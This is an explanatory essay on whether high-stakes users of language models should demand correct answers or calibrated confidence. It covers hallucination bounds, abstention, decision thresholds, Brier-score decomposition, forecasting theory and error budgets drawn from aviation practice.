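# Calibrated answers and correct answers as reliability targets for high-stakes AI outputs

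## What it means for an answer to be correct or calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Engineers now apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will answer every question correctly, so a hospital or law firm that wants to rely on one may instead ask that the model give each answer a probability that matches how often it is right, and withhold the answer when that probability is too low.

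Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely take an antibiotic that came onto the market last month. The model might reply "Yes", or "Yes, with 70% confidence", or that it does not know and the pharmacist should check the manufacturer's data. If the true answer is no, the first reply is an error that gives the pharmacist no warning. The second is also wrong, but a pharmacist who trusts the number will expect about three in ten such answers to be wrong, which is reason enough to check when the risk is a bleed. The third is an abstention, which avoids error but leaves the question unanswered.

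### Ten forecasts

Confidence here means the probability a system gives that its answer is correct. A system is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The statistician Philip Dawid illustrated the idea in 1982 with a weather forecaster. On days with a forecast of 30% rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. We can judge whether a single answer is correct, but we need a batch of answers to judge whether 70% was the right confidence to give it. Here are four imaginary systems with ten answers each.

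| System | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Mean confidence when right / when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on five answers, 40% on five | 4 of the five at 80%, 2 of the five at 40% | 0 | 67% / 50% |
| B | 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 | 60% / 60% |
| C | 60% on all ten | 9 | 30 points | 60% / 60% |
| D | 20% on all ten | 2 | 0 | 20% / 20% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed fraction correct, computed by grouping answers by confidence and weighting each group's gap by its size. System C is the most accurate of the four systems but the only uncalibrated one. System D is perfectly calibrated, though it is wrong eight times in ten. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes extreme versions of both cases. A model that gives only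 wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has no calibration error, while a model that gives only right answers with 0% confidence has the worst calibration error possible.

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and the same calibration error, yet A is plainly more useful. Its confidence tends to be higher when it is right. This property is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B has none. It resembles the forecaster described by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning and is calibrated without telling anyone when to carry an umbrella. (The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, rewards calibration and discrimination together.)

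Deployed systems can come close to B. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting which patients would later lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model's mean confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions with a confidence of 75 or above had a lower error rate than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong.

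Discrimination matters most when a system may abstain. With a confidence threshold of 50%, a system answers only when its confidence is at least 50%. System A then answers five questions and gets four right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80%, while its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls to 50%. No threshold helps system B, because it would answer every question at any threshold up to 60% and none at a higher one.

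Ten answers are enough to illustrate the definitions but far too few to test a real system. Even if a system is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, it will get exactly four out of five such answers right only about 41% of the time.

### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence from uncertainty, which people often use as opposites. Confidence concerns one specific answer, while uncertainty measures how widely belief spreads over all the possible answers. If a model puts 50% on one diagnosis, the other 50% might be on a single rival or split among fifty rare conditions at 1% each. Confidence in the first diagnosis is the same either way, but entropy, the usual measure of spread, is 1 bit with one rival and about 3.8 bits with fifty.

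The difference affects what a doctor should do next. With two candidates, one well-chosen test may be enough to decide between them; with fifty-one, the doctor probably needs a wider work-up. Hu and colleagues tie confidence to accepting or ranking an answer, and uncertainty to the decision to abstain or to consult an outside tool. A calibration target as defined above covers only confidence, so a system can meet it without giving any information about the alternatives.

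### Why nobody can promise correctness

Some questions have no answer that a model could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists missing information and ambiguous wording among the reasons why accuracy in real use stays below 100%, regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason. Models can also get easy questions wrong. Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026), so it was not fully dependable on about one easy question in thirteen.

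Those observations are about particular systems, and better systems may improve on those results. Kalai and colleagues instead prove a theorem about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. They show that pretraining would lead to errors even if that text contained none.

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text comes only from V. It then compares generating text with classifying it. In the classification task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a text is equally likely to be a sample of training text or a randomly chosen error, and the classifier must decide which it is. Any language model can be used as a classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|,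 where |E| is the number of possible errors. It can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text, and each kind of failure corresponds to a flaw in how the model generates text.

- It may accept an error. Each particular error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so it weighs at least twice as much in what the model writes.
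- It may reject valid text, because the model gives that text too low a probability. A calibrated model puts as large a share of its own output below the cut-off as the training text has there. Valid texts below the cut-off can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, a small amount when errors vastly outnumber truths. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two gives the result:

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in Is-It-Valid) − |V|/|E| − δ

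The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of training text that does. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would lower the training loss, and a flexible model would learn to make that simple adjustment. When δ is small, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

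The inequality matters little where recognition is easy, as with spelling, but it matters for facts that follow no pattern. The standard example is birthdays, which can't be inferred from a person's name. To estimate how many such facts the training text lacks, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

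The exact bound holds with 99% probability and subtracts some small corrections from the 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the corrections lower it to about 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated method that errs on no more than about 20%, so the bound can't be tightened much.

Small-scale experiments support the general relation. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because the models also became less calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated a small language model by repeating 5% of its training biographies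 ten times late in training, which reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two other models, the best version of this method reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%.

The theorem covers fewer errors than its headline suggests. It does not explain errors about country capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training text, or errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. It also does not explain invented book references, since most real titles appear many times too; Kalai and colleagues attribute those inventions to models that store such facts badly. The original 2023 version assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could never discover anything under this assumption, and replaces it with one in which some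 unseen statements are more plausible than others. A model can then be right about things it never read, though it still produces falsehoods in proportion. Drug interactions probably fall somewhere between arbitrary facts and facts that follow rules. A pharmacologist can predict some from how the body breaks a drug down, but learns of others only from case reports.

### Why abstention escapes the bound

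The theorem still applies if many examples of "I don't know" are added to the training text. Kalai and colleagues count abstentions as valid text, but a calibrated pretrained model abstains about as often as the training text does, which doesn't mean it abstains whenever it lacks the fact.

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. If the training text gives a real answer to nine questions in ten, δ is 0.9 and the lower bound drops below zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the less extreme example of a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Developers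 can train a model further to abstain far more often than ordinary text does.

Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of questions a model answers. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Among the questions each model answered, o4-mini was correct on 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 46%. o4-mini still ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for errors. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so allowing a model to abstain doesn't guarantee that it will judge well when to do so.

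### Two senses of calibration

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses "calibrated" to describe the probabilities with which a model generates text, which are the product of its next-word probabilities. A calibration target concerns the confidence that a system reports about an answer, so the paper's theorem is not an argument against asking for calibration in this sense.

If a pretrained model has never seen a person's birthday, the best it can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and those probabilities are calibrated. But to generate text, the model draws one date and writes a statement such as "born on 10 September", which is wrong 364 times in 365 and doesn't show how low the model's confidence was. A system that wrote "10 September, confidence 0.3%" would be calibrated in the sense a user cares about, and one that withheld every answer below 50% confidence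 would make no error here. All three systems could have the same knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models (those trained further to behave as people want) "should be poorly calibrated", they mean that the models should stop matching the frequencies of text. Such models can still report calibrated confidence in their answers.

A model can be calibrated in one sense without being calibrated in the other. Kalai and Vempala note that old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, had naturally calibrated word probabilities but wrote mostly gibberish. The two senses overlap in multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter and its next-word probability can serve as a confidence. But the number a model writes when asked for its confidence may be quite different from that probability. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models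 Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested a group of now outdated models, including GPT-4, on 2,487 medical exam questions. Every model gave written confidences above 80 out of 100 whether its answers were right or wrong. The probabilities of the chosen letters were also high, but they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was correct.

A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any single word doesn't measure a model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and used the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated by this measure without being trained for it. Calibration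 was no longer reliable after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and most people who use a chatbot today are using a model with both.

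## Why calibration can stand in for correctness

A hospital that cannot get a guarantee that an AI's answers are correct still has to decide which ones to use. If the AI's confidence is calibrated and the hospital can estimate how much harm an error would do, it can decide by calculating the expected harm of using each answer.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. L is then the number of right answers needed to make up for one error. An answer that has probability p of being correct is worth, on average,

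p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)p − L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the threshold, t. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, t is 50%. It rises to 75% when L is 3, 95% when L is 19 and 99% when L is 99. (If abstaining also costs something, say c points for a reviewer's time, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L).)

The rule uses the probability that an answer is correct, and calibration lets the user substitute the system's stated confidence for that probability. If cases are grouped by stated confidence, a calibrated system gets a fraction p of the answers right in the group with confidence p, so each answer in that group scores (1 + L)p − L on average. It is best to answer the whole group if p is above t and to abstain on all of it if p is below t. Answering some of the group at random scores something in between. Since the total score is the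 sum over the groups, no other rule based on stated confidence does better on average than treating that confidence as the probability of being correct.

The same holds for decisions with more options than answering and abstaining. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) express it through swap regret in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. A decision maker has swap regret if replacing every instance of one action with some other action would have given a better result. In their example, a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. A person earns a point each day their decision about taking an umbrella suits the weather. If they take one only when the forecast is above 50%, they average 0.8 points a day, and no swap would raise that average. In general, forecasts are calibrated if and only if acting on them at face value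 leaves no swap regret in any decision task. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) credits this equivalence to the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra.

The words "any decision task" matter to a developer with many customers. An error does very different amounts of harm at a cancer clinic and a travel agency, and the developer may not know how much in either case. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes predictions that many unsophisticated users with different goals can all treat as correct when they choose what to do. A single accuracy figure can't serve them all, because 95% accuracy is ample for some users and ruinous for others, depending on how much harm an error does.

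Somebody still has to apply the confidence threshold, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model trained to be responsive may give a diagnosis even when it has low confidence in it.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose L = 19, so the threshold is 95%, and two calibrated models each get 800 of 1,000 cases right. Model A states 80% confidence on every case. Model B states 98% on 700 cases, of which it gets 686 right, and 38% on the other 300, of which it gets 114 right.

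Model A never reaches the threshold, so it answers nothing and scores 0. Model B answers 700 cases with 14 errors and scores 686 − 14 × 19 = 420. If either model answered all 1,000 cases, it would score −3,000.

Now compare two models that give no confidence and always answer. One with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors and scores 950 − 950 = 0. One with 99% accuracy makes ten errors and scores 800. The ranking changes with the cost of an error:

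| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold | Model A | Model B | 95% accurate, always answers | 99% accurate, always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 672 | 900 | 980 |
| 3 | 75% | 200 | 644 | 800 | 960 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 420 | 0 | 800 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | −4,000 | 0 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0 | 0 | −9,000 | −1,000 |

At L = 19, Model B is as valuable as a model that always answers and is right 97.1% of the time, although B itself is right only 80% of the time. In this sense, calibration can stand in for correctness. Correctness is still better, because the model with 99% accuracy is nearly twice as valuable as B and answers every question.

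The scores for A and B never fall below zero, because the threshold rule stops a calibrated system from answering when the average answer would do harm. The other two models' scores can fall below zero, but their users could prevent this. For example, a hospital that knew from testing that a model was right 99% of the time could decline to use it for any task with L above 99. The hospital would then be attaching a calibrated confidence of 99% to every answer.

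Model B's advantage depends on its confidence being accurate near the threshold. If the 700 answers it gives with 98% confidence were right only 94% of the time, 42 would be wrong and the score would drop from 420 to −140, yet the calibration error would be just 2.8 points. When a model chooses between answering and abstaining, trusting miscalibrated confidence can lower its score per case by up to 1 + L times the calibration error, compared with the best use of the same confidence. The maximum loss from a given calibration error is therefore ten times as large at L = 19 as at L = 1. For decisions in general, Bairaktari and colleagues cite a bound on this loss of twice the calibration error when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

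### What the Brier score measures

Models A and B have the same accuracy and the same calibration error of zero, so neither measure can separate them. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, does. Model A misses by 0.2 on the 80% of cases it gets right and by 0.8 on the rest, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Model B scores about 0.084, and lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

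Brier score = calibration − resolution + base uncertainty

| | Calibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.076 | 0.16 | 0.084 |

The calibration part is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the fraction correct, whereas calibration error uses the unsquared gap. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared distance between each confidence group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. B's groups are right 98% and 38% of the time, both far from the overall 80%, while A has only one group. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.8 × 0.2 for both models. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) combines resolution and base uncertainty into a single refinement score, which measures the variation in outcomes among cases with the same forecast.

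The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a system gets its best (lowest) expected score by stating the actual probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is q and the system states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. There are many other proper rules, such as the logarithmic score, and calibration does not depend on which one an evaluator prefers. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated by the squared measure are also calibrated by every bounded proper rule.

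The stakes can be rescaled, without changing the threshold, so that a wrong answer incurs a loss of t and withholding a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t. The threshold rule's average loss, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally, is then exactly half the Brier score.

This also explains why a model with a better Brier score can be worse for a particular user. If the model that is 95% accurate gives every answer a confidence of 95%, its Brier score is 0.0475, which is much better than Model B's 0.084. Yet at L = 19 that model is worth nothing, while B is worth 420. Thresholds above 90% make up only a tenth of the average, but they may be the only ones that matter to a high-stakes user.

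### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is easy to achieve. A developer can test a model once, find that it is right 80% of the time and attach "80%" to every answer, which produces Model A. Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster can do the same by announcing the average chance of rain every morning.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated over a long run whatever the weather does, without even knowing how often it rains. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise, but one who picks forecasts partly at random can still become calibrated.

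Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can stay close to calibrated however Nature chooses the weather. If Nature had to announce its method in advance, including the odds of any dice it would roll, the forecaster could work out tomorrow's chance of rain, round it to the nearest tenth, and be calibrated to within about the rounding. Nature gains whatever the forecaster loses, and by the minimax theorem, moving second brings no advantage in such a game when both sides can randomise. So some random forecasting method must do just as well when Nature announces nothing. The forecaster only needs to see each day's weather before giving the next forecast.

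Stricter tests don't remove the problem. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, and the forecast is always 50%. The forecast matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but it always rains after two dry days. An examiner could add a check for that pattern and many others like it. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that produce a result in a finite time and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass. For every such test, some method lets an ignorant forecaster pass too. The method may be hard to carry out. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers.

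These results are a good reason not to treat calibration as evidence of expertise, but they do less to weaken the argument from the threshold rule. Someone who follows a calibrated but ignorant forecaster has no swap regret, and "always abstain" is one of the swaps, so in the long run that person does no worse than they would with no forecaster. The forecaster's ignorance shows up as low coverage, as with Model A, which is useless but harmless at L = 19.

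An evaluator has to measure discrimination to find out whether a system is also useful. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. Forecasters can't use a trick to bring it down to zero. If each day's rain is an independent coin toss, every forecaster's score will be about 0.25 or worse in the long run. A proper score can't certify one forecaster in isolation, because nobody knows in advance what the best achievable score would be, but it is a good way to compare two. Foster and Vohra also describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted, which an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. A hospital will therefore learn more from running two models on the same cases than from a calibration figure for one of them.

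Calibration's being easy to achieve is also an advantage, because a developer can add it to a system that already discriminates well. A model might sort the 1,000 cases exactly as Model B does but assign 90% confidence where B assigns 98%, and 60% where B assigns 38%. At L = 19 it answers none of them. If the developer replaces each confidence level with the observed fraction correct at that level, the model becomes Model B and scores 420 points. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating": lowering the Brier score by its entire calibration component without losing any refinement. They prove that a forecaster can also do this as forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Nothing as simple could turn Model A into Model B, because A's confidence contains no information about which cases are hard.

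### Averages and single cases

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers and guarantees nothing about the next one. A patient harmed by one of Model B's 14 errors is not helped by the 686 answers that were right. This is a fair objection to calibration as a target, but it applies equally to a correctness target of 99%, which allows ten errors in 1,000 cases without identifying which cases they are. Only a guarantee that every answer is correct would meet the objection, and nobody can give that guarantee for a general-purpose model.

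The complaint is stronger when patients differ in a way that the confidence doesn't reflect. Suppose the 700 answers that B gives with 98% confidence include 600 about common drugs, all of them right, and 100 about new drugs, of which 86 are right. The total is still 686, so B is still calibrated. But at L = 19 the answers about new drugs score 86 − 14 × 19 = −180, and all the harm falls on the patients who take those drugs. A rule that abstained on new drugs would raise B's total from 420 to 600. This doesn't contradict the result about taking confidence at face value, which covers only rules based on confidence alone.

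Dawid doubted that forecasters could make sense of a demand that confidence equal the true probability in each individual case. To find the true chance of rain on a particular day, someone would have to pick out all the days that were the same in every relevant respect, and forecasters would probably disagree about which days those were. Calibration requires no such choice, which Dawid considered an advantage.

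An evaluator can still ask for calibration within groups that matter, such as new drugs or elderly patients. Dawid's theorem, which concerns what forecasters should expect of themselves, covers any set of days, as long as each day is chosen before anyone knows its weather. But evaluators will always miss some groups, and dividing the cases into more groups leaves fewer to test in each.

People who use a system often have information that it lacks. A doctor has seen the patient and may have good reason to depart from a calibrated 98%. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) warns that calling calibration sufficient for good decisions may draw attention to the wrong thing when the predictions go to human experts. The threshold rule is strongest when the system acts on its own or the user has no information to add.

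### Seidenfeld's objections

A forecaster is coherent if no set of bets they would accept is certain to lose them money. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. But real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible person would allow for the possibility that they are too. Dawid concluded that something was wrong with coherence as a complete theory of rational belief.

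In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used the theorem to argue against calibration. If every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, then long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. He also thought calibration was a bad standard in the short run, because it encourages forecasters to misreport what they believe.

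Scoring a model on calibration alone can reward it for hiding which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model has five answers with a 90% chance of being right and five with a 50% chance, all independent, and it knows these probabilities. If it states them honestly, the observed frequencies will still differ from 90% and 50% by chance, and the expected calibration part of its Brier score is 0.034. If it states 70% for all ten answers, the expected figure falls to 0.017, because chance variation averages out better over ten answers than over five. The full Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.17 to 0.21 on average.

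Seidenfeld's remaining objection is that questions may not be independent. If ten answers given at 90% confidence all rest on one mistaken belief about a drug, the ten errors reflect a single instance of bad luck or bad judgement. A calibration curve that counts them as ten separate failures will exaggerate the evidence, and a correction based on it may make later forecasts worse.

The long-run objection mostly doesn't apply to an AI system. It concerns what forecasters can conclude from their own opinions, whereas a hospital can check the system's record from outside. Dawid himself wrote that his dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed system, and gave a program for medical diagnosis as an example. Nobody regards such a program as infallible, so people use it while it seems to work and change or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. Dawid admitted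 that he could see no clear principles for deciding when that point had come. In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked him what finite run of events should persuade anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated.

The short-run objection still holds, and it affects how to write a target. A developer rewarded for low calibration error on a modest test set has a reason to make the model's confidence less informative. Rewarding a good Brier score, or another proper score, removes that reason. The warning about dependence also applies, especially to language models, because one gap in a model's training can produce the same mistake in thousands of conversations.

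### Calibration as reliability

Philosophers have also arrived at calibration, starting from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. This definition works for beliefs that are either true or false. But if someone is 70% confident of rain and it stays dry, the 70% was neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what would make a process for producing degrees of belief reliable.

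In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey considered a man who always reacts in the same way to yellow toadstools. Ramsey wrote that the best degree of belief for the man to have that one is poisonous is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. Jeffrey Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), develops this into a theory on which a process is reliable to the extent that the degrees of belief it produces are calibrated. Weng Hong Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016), starts instead from the grounds of a belief. On his account, roughly, 70% confidence is justified if beliefs held on those grounds have about a 70% chance of being true.

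Dunn saw that a reliable source of plain beliefs gives its user mostly truths, whereas a reliable source of degrees of belief may always give 50% and bring nobody closer to the truth. In *What Is Justified Credence?* (2021), Richard Pettigrew asks both Dunn and Tang why anyone should care about this second kind of reliability, and argues that their theories give the same verdicts in every case. His own answer is that a degree of belief is justified if no other degree of belief held on the same grounds would have a higher expected accuracy. When a proper scoring rule measures accuracy, the calibrated value has the highest expected accuracy. Calibration is then the best anyone can do with given grounds, and finding better grounds is a separate achievement, just as resolution is separate from calibration in the Brier score.

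The analogy gives some support to treating calibration as a kind of reliability, not just a fallback for systems that fail to be right. It doesn't establish that a miscalibrated source is irrational. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when we can infer irrationality from studies in which, say, only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true. A hospital doesn't need to answer that question, because overconfidence at the threshold does it the same harm whether or not it was reasonable.

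### The case for a primary target

In November 2026 Hu and colleagues argued that calibration should become a primary target, alongside accuracy, for evaluating and training language models. They want every benchmark to report calibration error and Brier scores next to accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration measure in the reports on major models that followed, including those on GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Some of those reports give accuracy on factual questions, but a customer cannot fill in the Model A and Model B columns of the table above from accuracy alone.

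Hu and colleagues use "miscalibration" broadly, to cover confident errors, models that can't pick random numbers evenly and models that write stereotyped stories. These may be separate faults with separate remedies, such as letting a model look facts up, but Hu and colleagues argue that the remedies need calibration too. A detector of false statements must estimate how likely a statement is to be false, and a program that routes questions to specialised models must estimate which of them is competent. Their argument is persuasive for faults that involve a decision to trust an answer or hand over a question, since that decision uses a threshold, but less so for stereotyped stories. They describe their framework as diagnostic, not causal, so it can't establish that better calibration would cure the other faults.

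They reject the suggestion that progress will solve the problem without special effort, arguing that larger models are not automatically better calibrated. Their main evidence is a study of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which errors built up during writing at about the same rate regardless of size. That study concerns the probabilities with which models generate text, so it provides little evidence about whether larger models report better-calibrated confidence in their answers, which is what matters for a calibration target.

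Hu and colleagues distinguish having a confidence from displaying it. A system can hide the number and use it only to decide when to search, ask a question or call for a human. This is their reply to people who think a degree of overconfidence is useful because users like direct answers and often want a single best one. The reply seems right, since the threshold rule uses the number without anyone having to read it.

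Their case is weakest in its example of why accuracy isn't enough, and many advocates of calibration share this weakness. They compare two models that both score 90%. One is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, while the other expresses doubt where it should. But if the first model's constant confidence is 90%, it is perfectly calibrated. It lacks discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A developer who targeted only accuracy and calibration error could meet the calibration target with that model, so the Brier score is the safer of their two recommended measures to optimise.

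They propose that whoever provides the model should make sure its confidence matches observed outcomes, and whoever deploys it should set the thresholds according to the downsides of errors, abstentions and human review in that setting. They don't claim that perfect calibration is always achievable, or even desirable in every use.

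## Choosing the target a high-stakes use demands

Before setting a target, a buyer has to work out what counts as a failure, how many failures are tolerable, whether a test could show that the system stays within that limit, and whether anyone can check its individual outputs. The answers may rule out a correctness target, a calibration target or both.

### Defining failure, conditions and evidence

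A figure such as "99% reliable" means nothing until someone specifies 99% of what. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For a tool that checks drug doses, failure might mean passing a dose that could seriously harm the patient. The conditions might be use with adult inpatients at one hospital, and the evidence might be a test on past prescriptions followed by monitoring in use. Changes to the system can make that evidence out of date, so Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow.

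They also define failure differently from a benchmark that counts right answers. They consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or refers the case to a person. But the abstention has to be justified, because otherwise a dose checker that sent every order to a pharmacist would count as perfectly reliable. The buyer should therefore also set a minimum share of cases the system must answer, or a limit on needless referrals. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking false alarms and the time reviewers spend.

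One standard counts a correct answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning. This is harder to apply than judging the answer alone, because a model may write out its reasoning after reaching its answer, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the written reasoning as a certificate. If a pharmacist can look up the right dose, it seems reasonable to judge only the answer. The reasoning matters more when nobody can verify the answer before acting on it.

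The evidence also needs to include how much a system was used, because a count of failures alone doesn't give a failure rate. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report every time a car leaves autonomous mode. In records from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Collections of AI incidents rarely record how many tasks the systems performed, so they can show what goes wrong but not how often.

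### Writing an error budget

An error budget is the number of failures a user will accept over a stated amount of use. The user finds it by starting from the harm and working backwards.

Suppose an AI system checks 200,000 prescriptions a year at a hospital, and 1,000 of them contain a dangerous dose. The hospital will accept at most one patient a year being seriously harmed by a dangerous dose the system misses. If nurses catch 90% of the doses the system misses, and one in five of the rest does serious harm, each miss has a 2% chance of seriously harming someone. The system can then miss at most 50 dangerous doses a year, or 5% of them. Without the nurses, the limit would be five. Someone has to keep measuring the nurses' catch rate, because the limit depends on it.

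Unlike the threshold rule, a budget limits total harm. Over 200,000 cases like those in the earlier example, Model B would make 2,800 errors, even though every answer was worth giving on average. Calibration makes the total easy to predict, because the expected number of errors is the sum of (1 − confidence) over all the answers the system gives. A buyer who finds the total too high can raise the threshold, use the system for fewer cases or add another check.

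Civil aviation has the most famous budget. US regulations require each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines this as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A failure condition is a particular way for the aircraft's systems to fail, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is often quoted as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but it applies to each condition separately, and one aircraft can have many. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous conditions, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which might cause physical distress and possibly injuries.

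The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which left one per ten million hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Meeting them is also not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a calculated rate of one per billion hours doesn't suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

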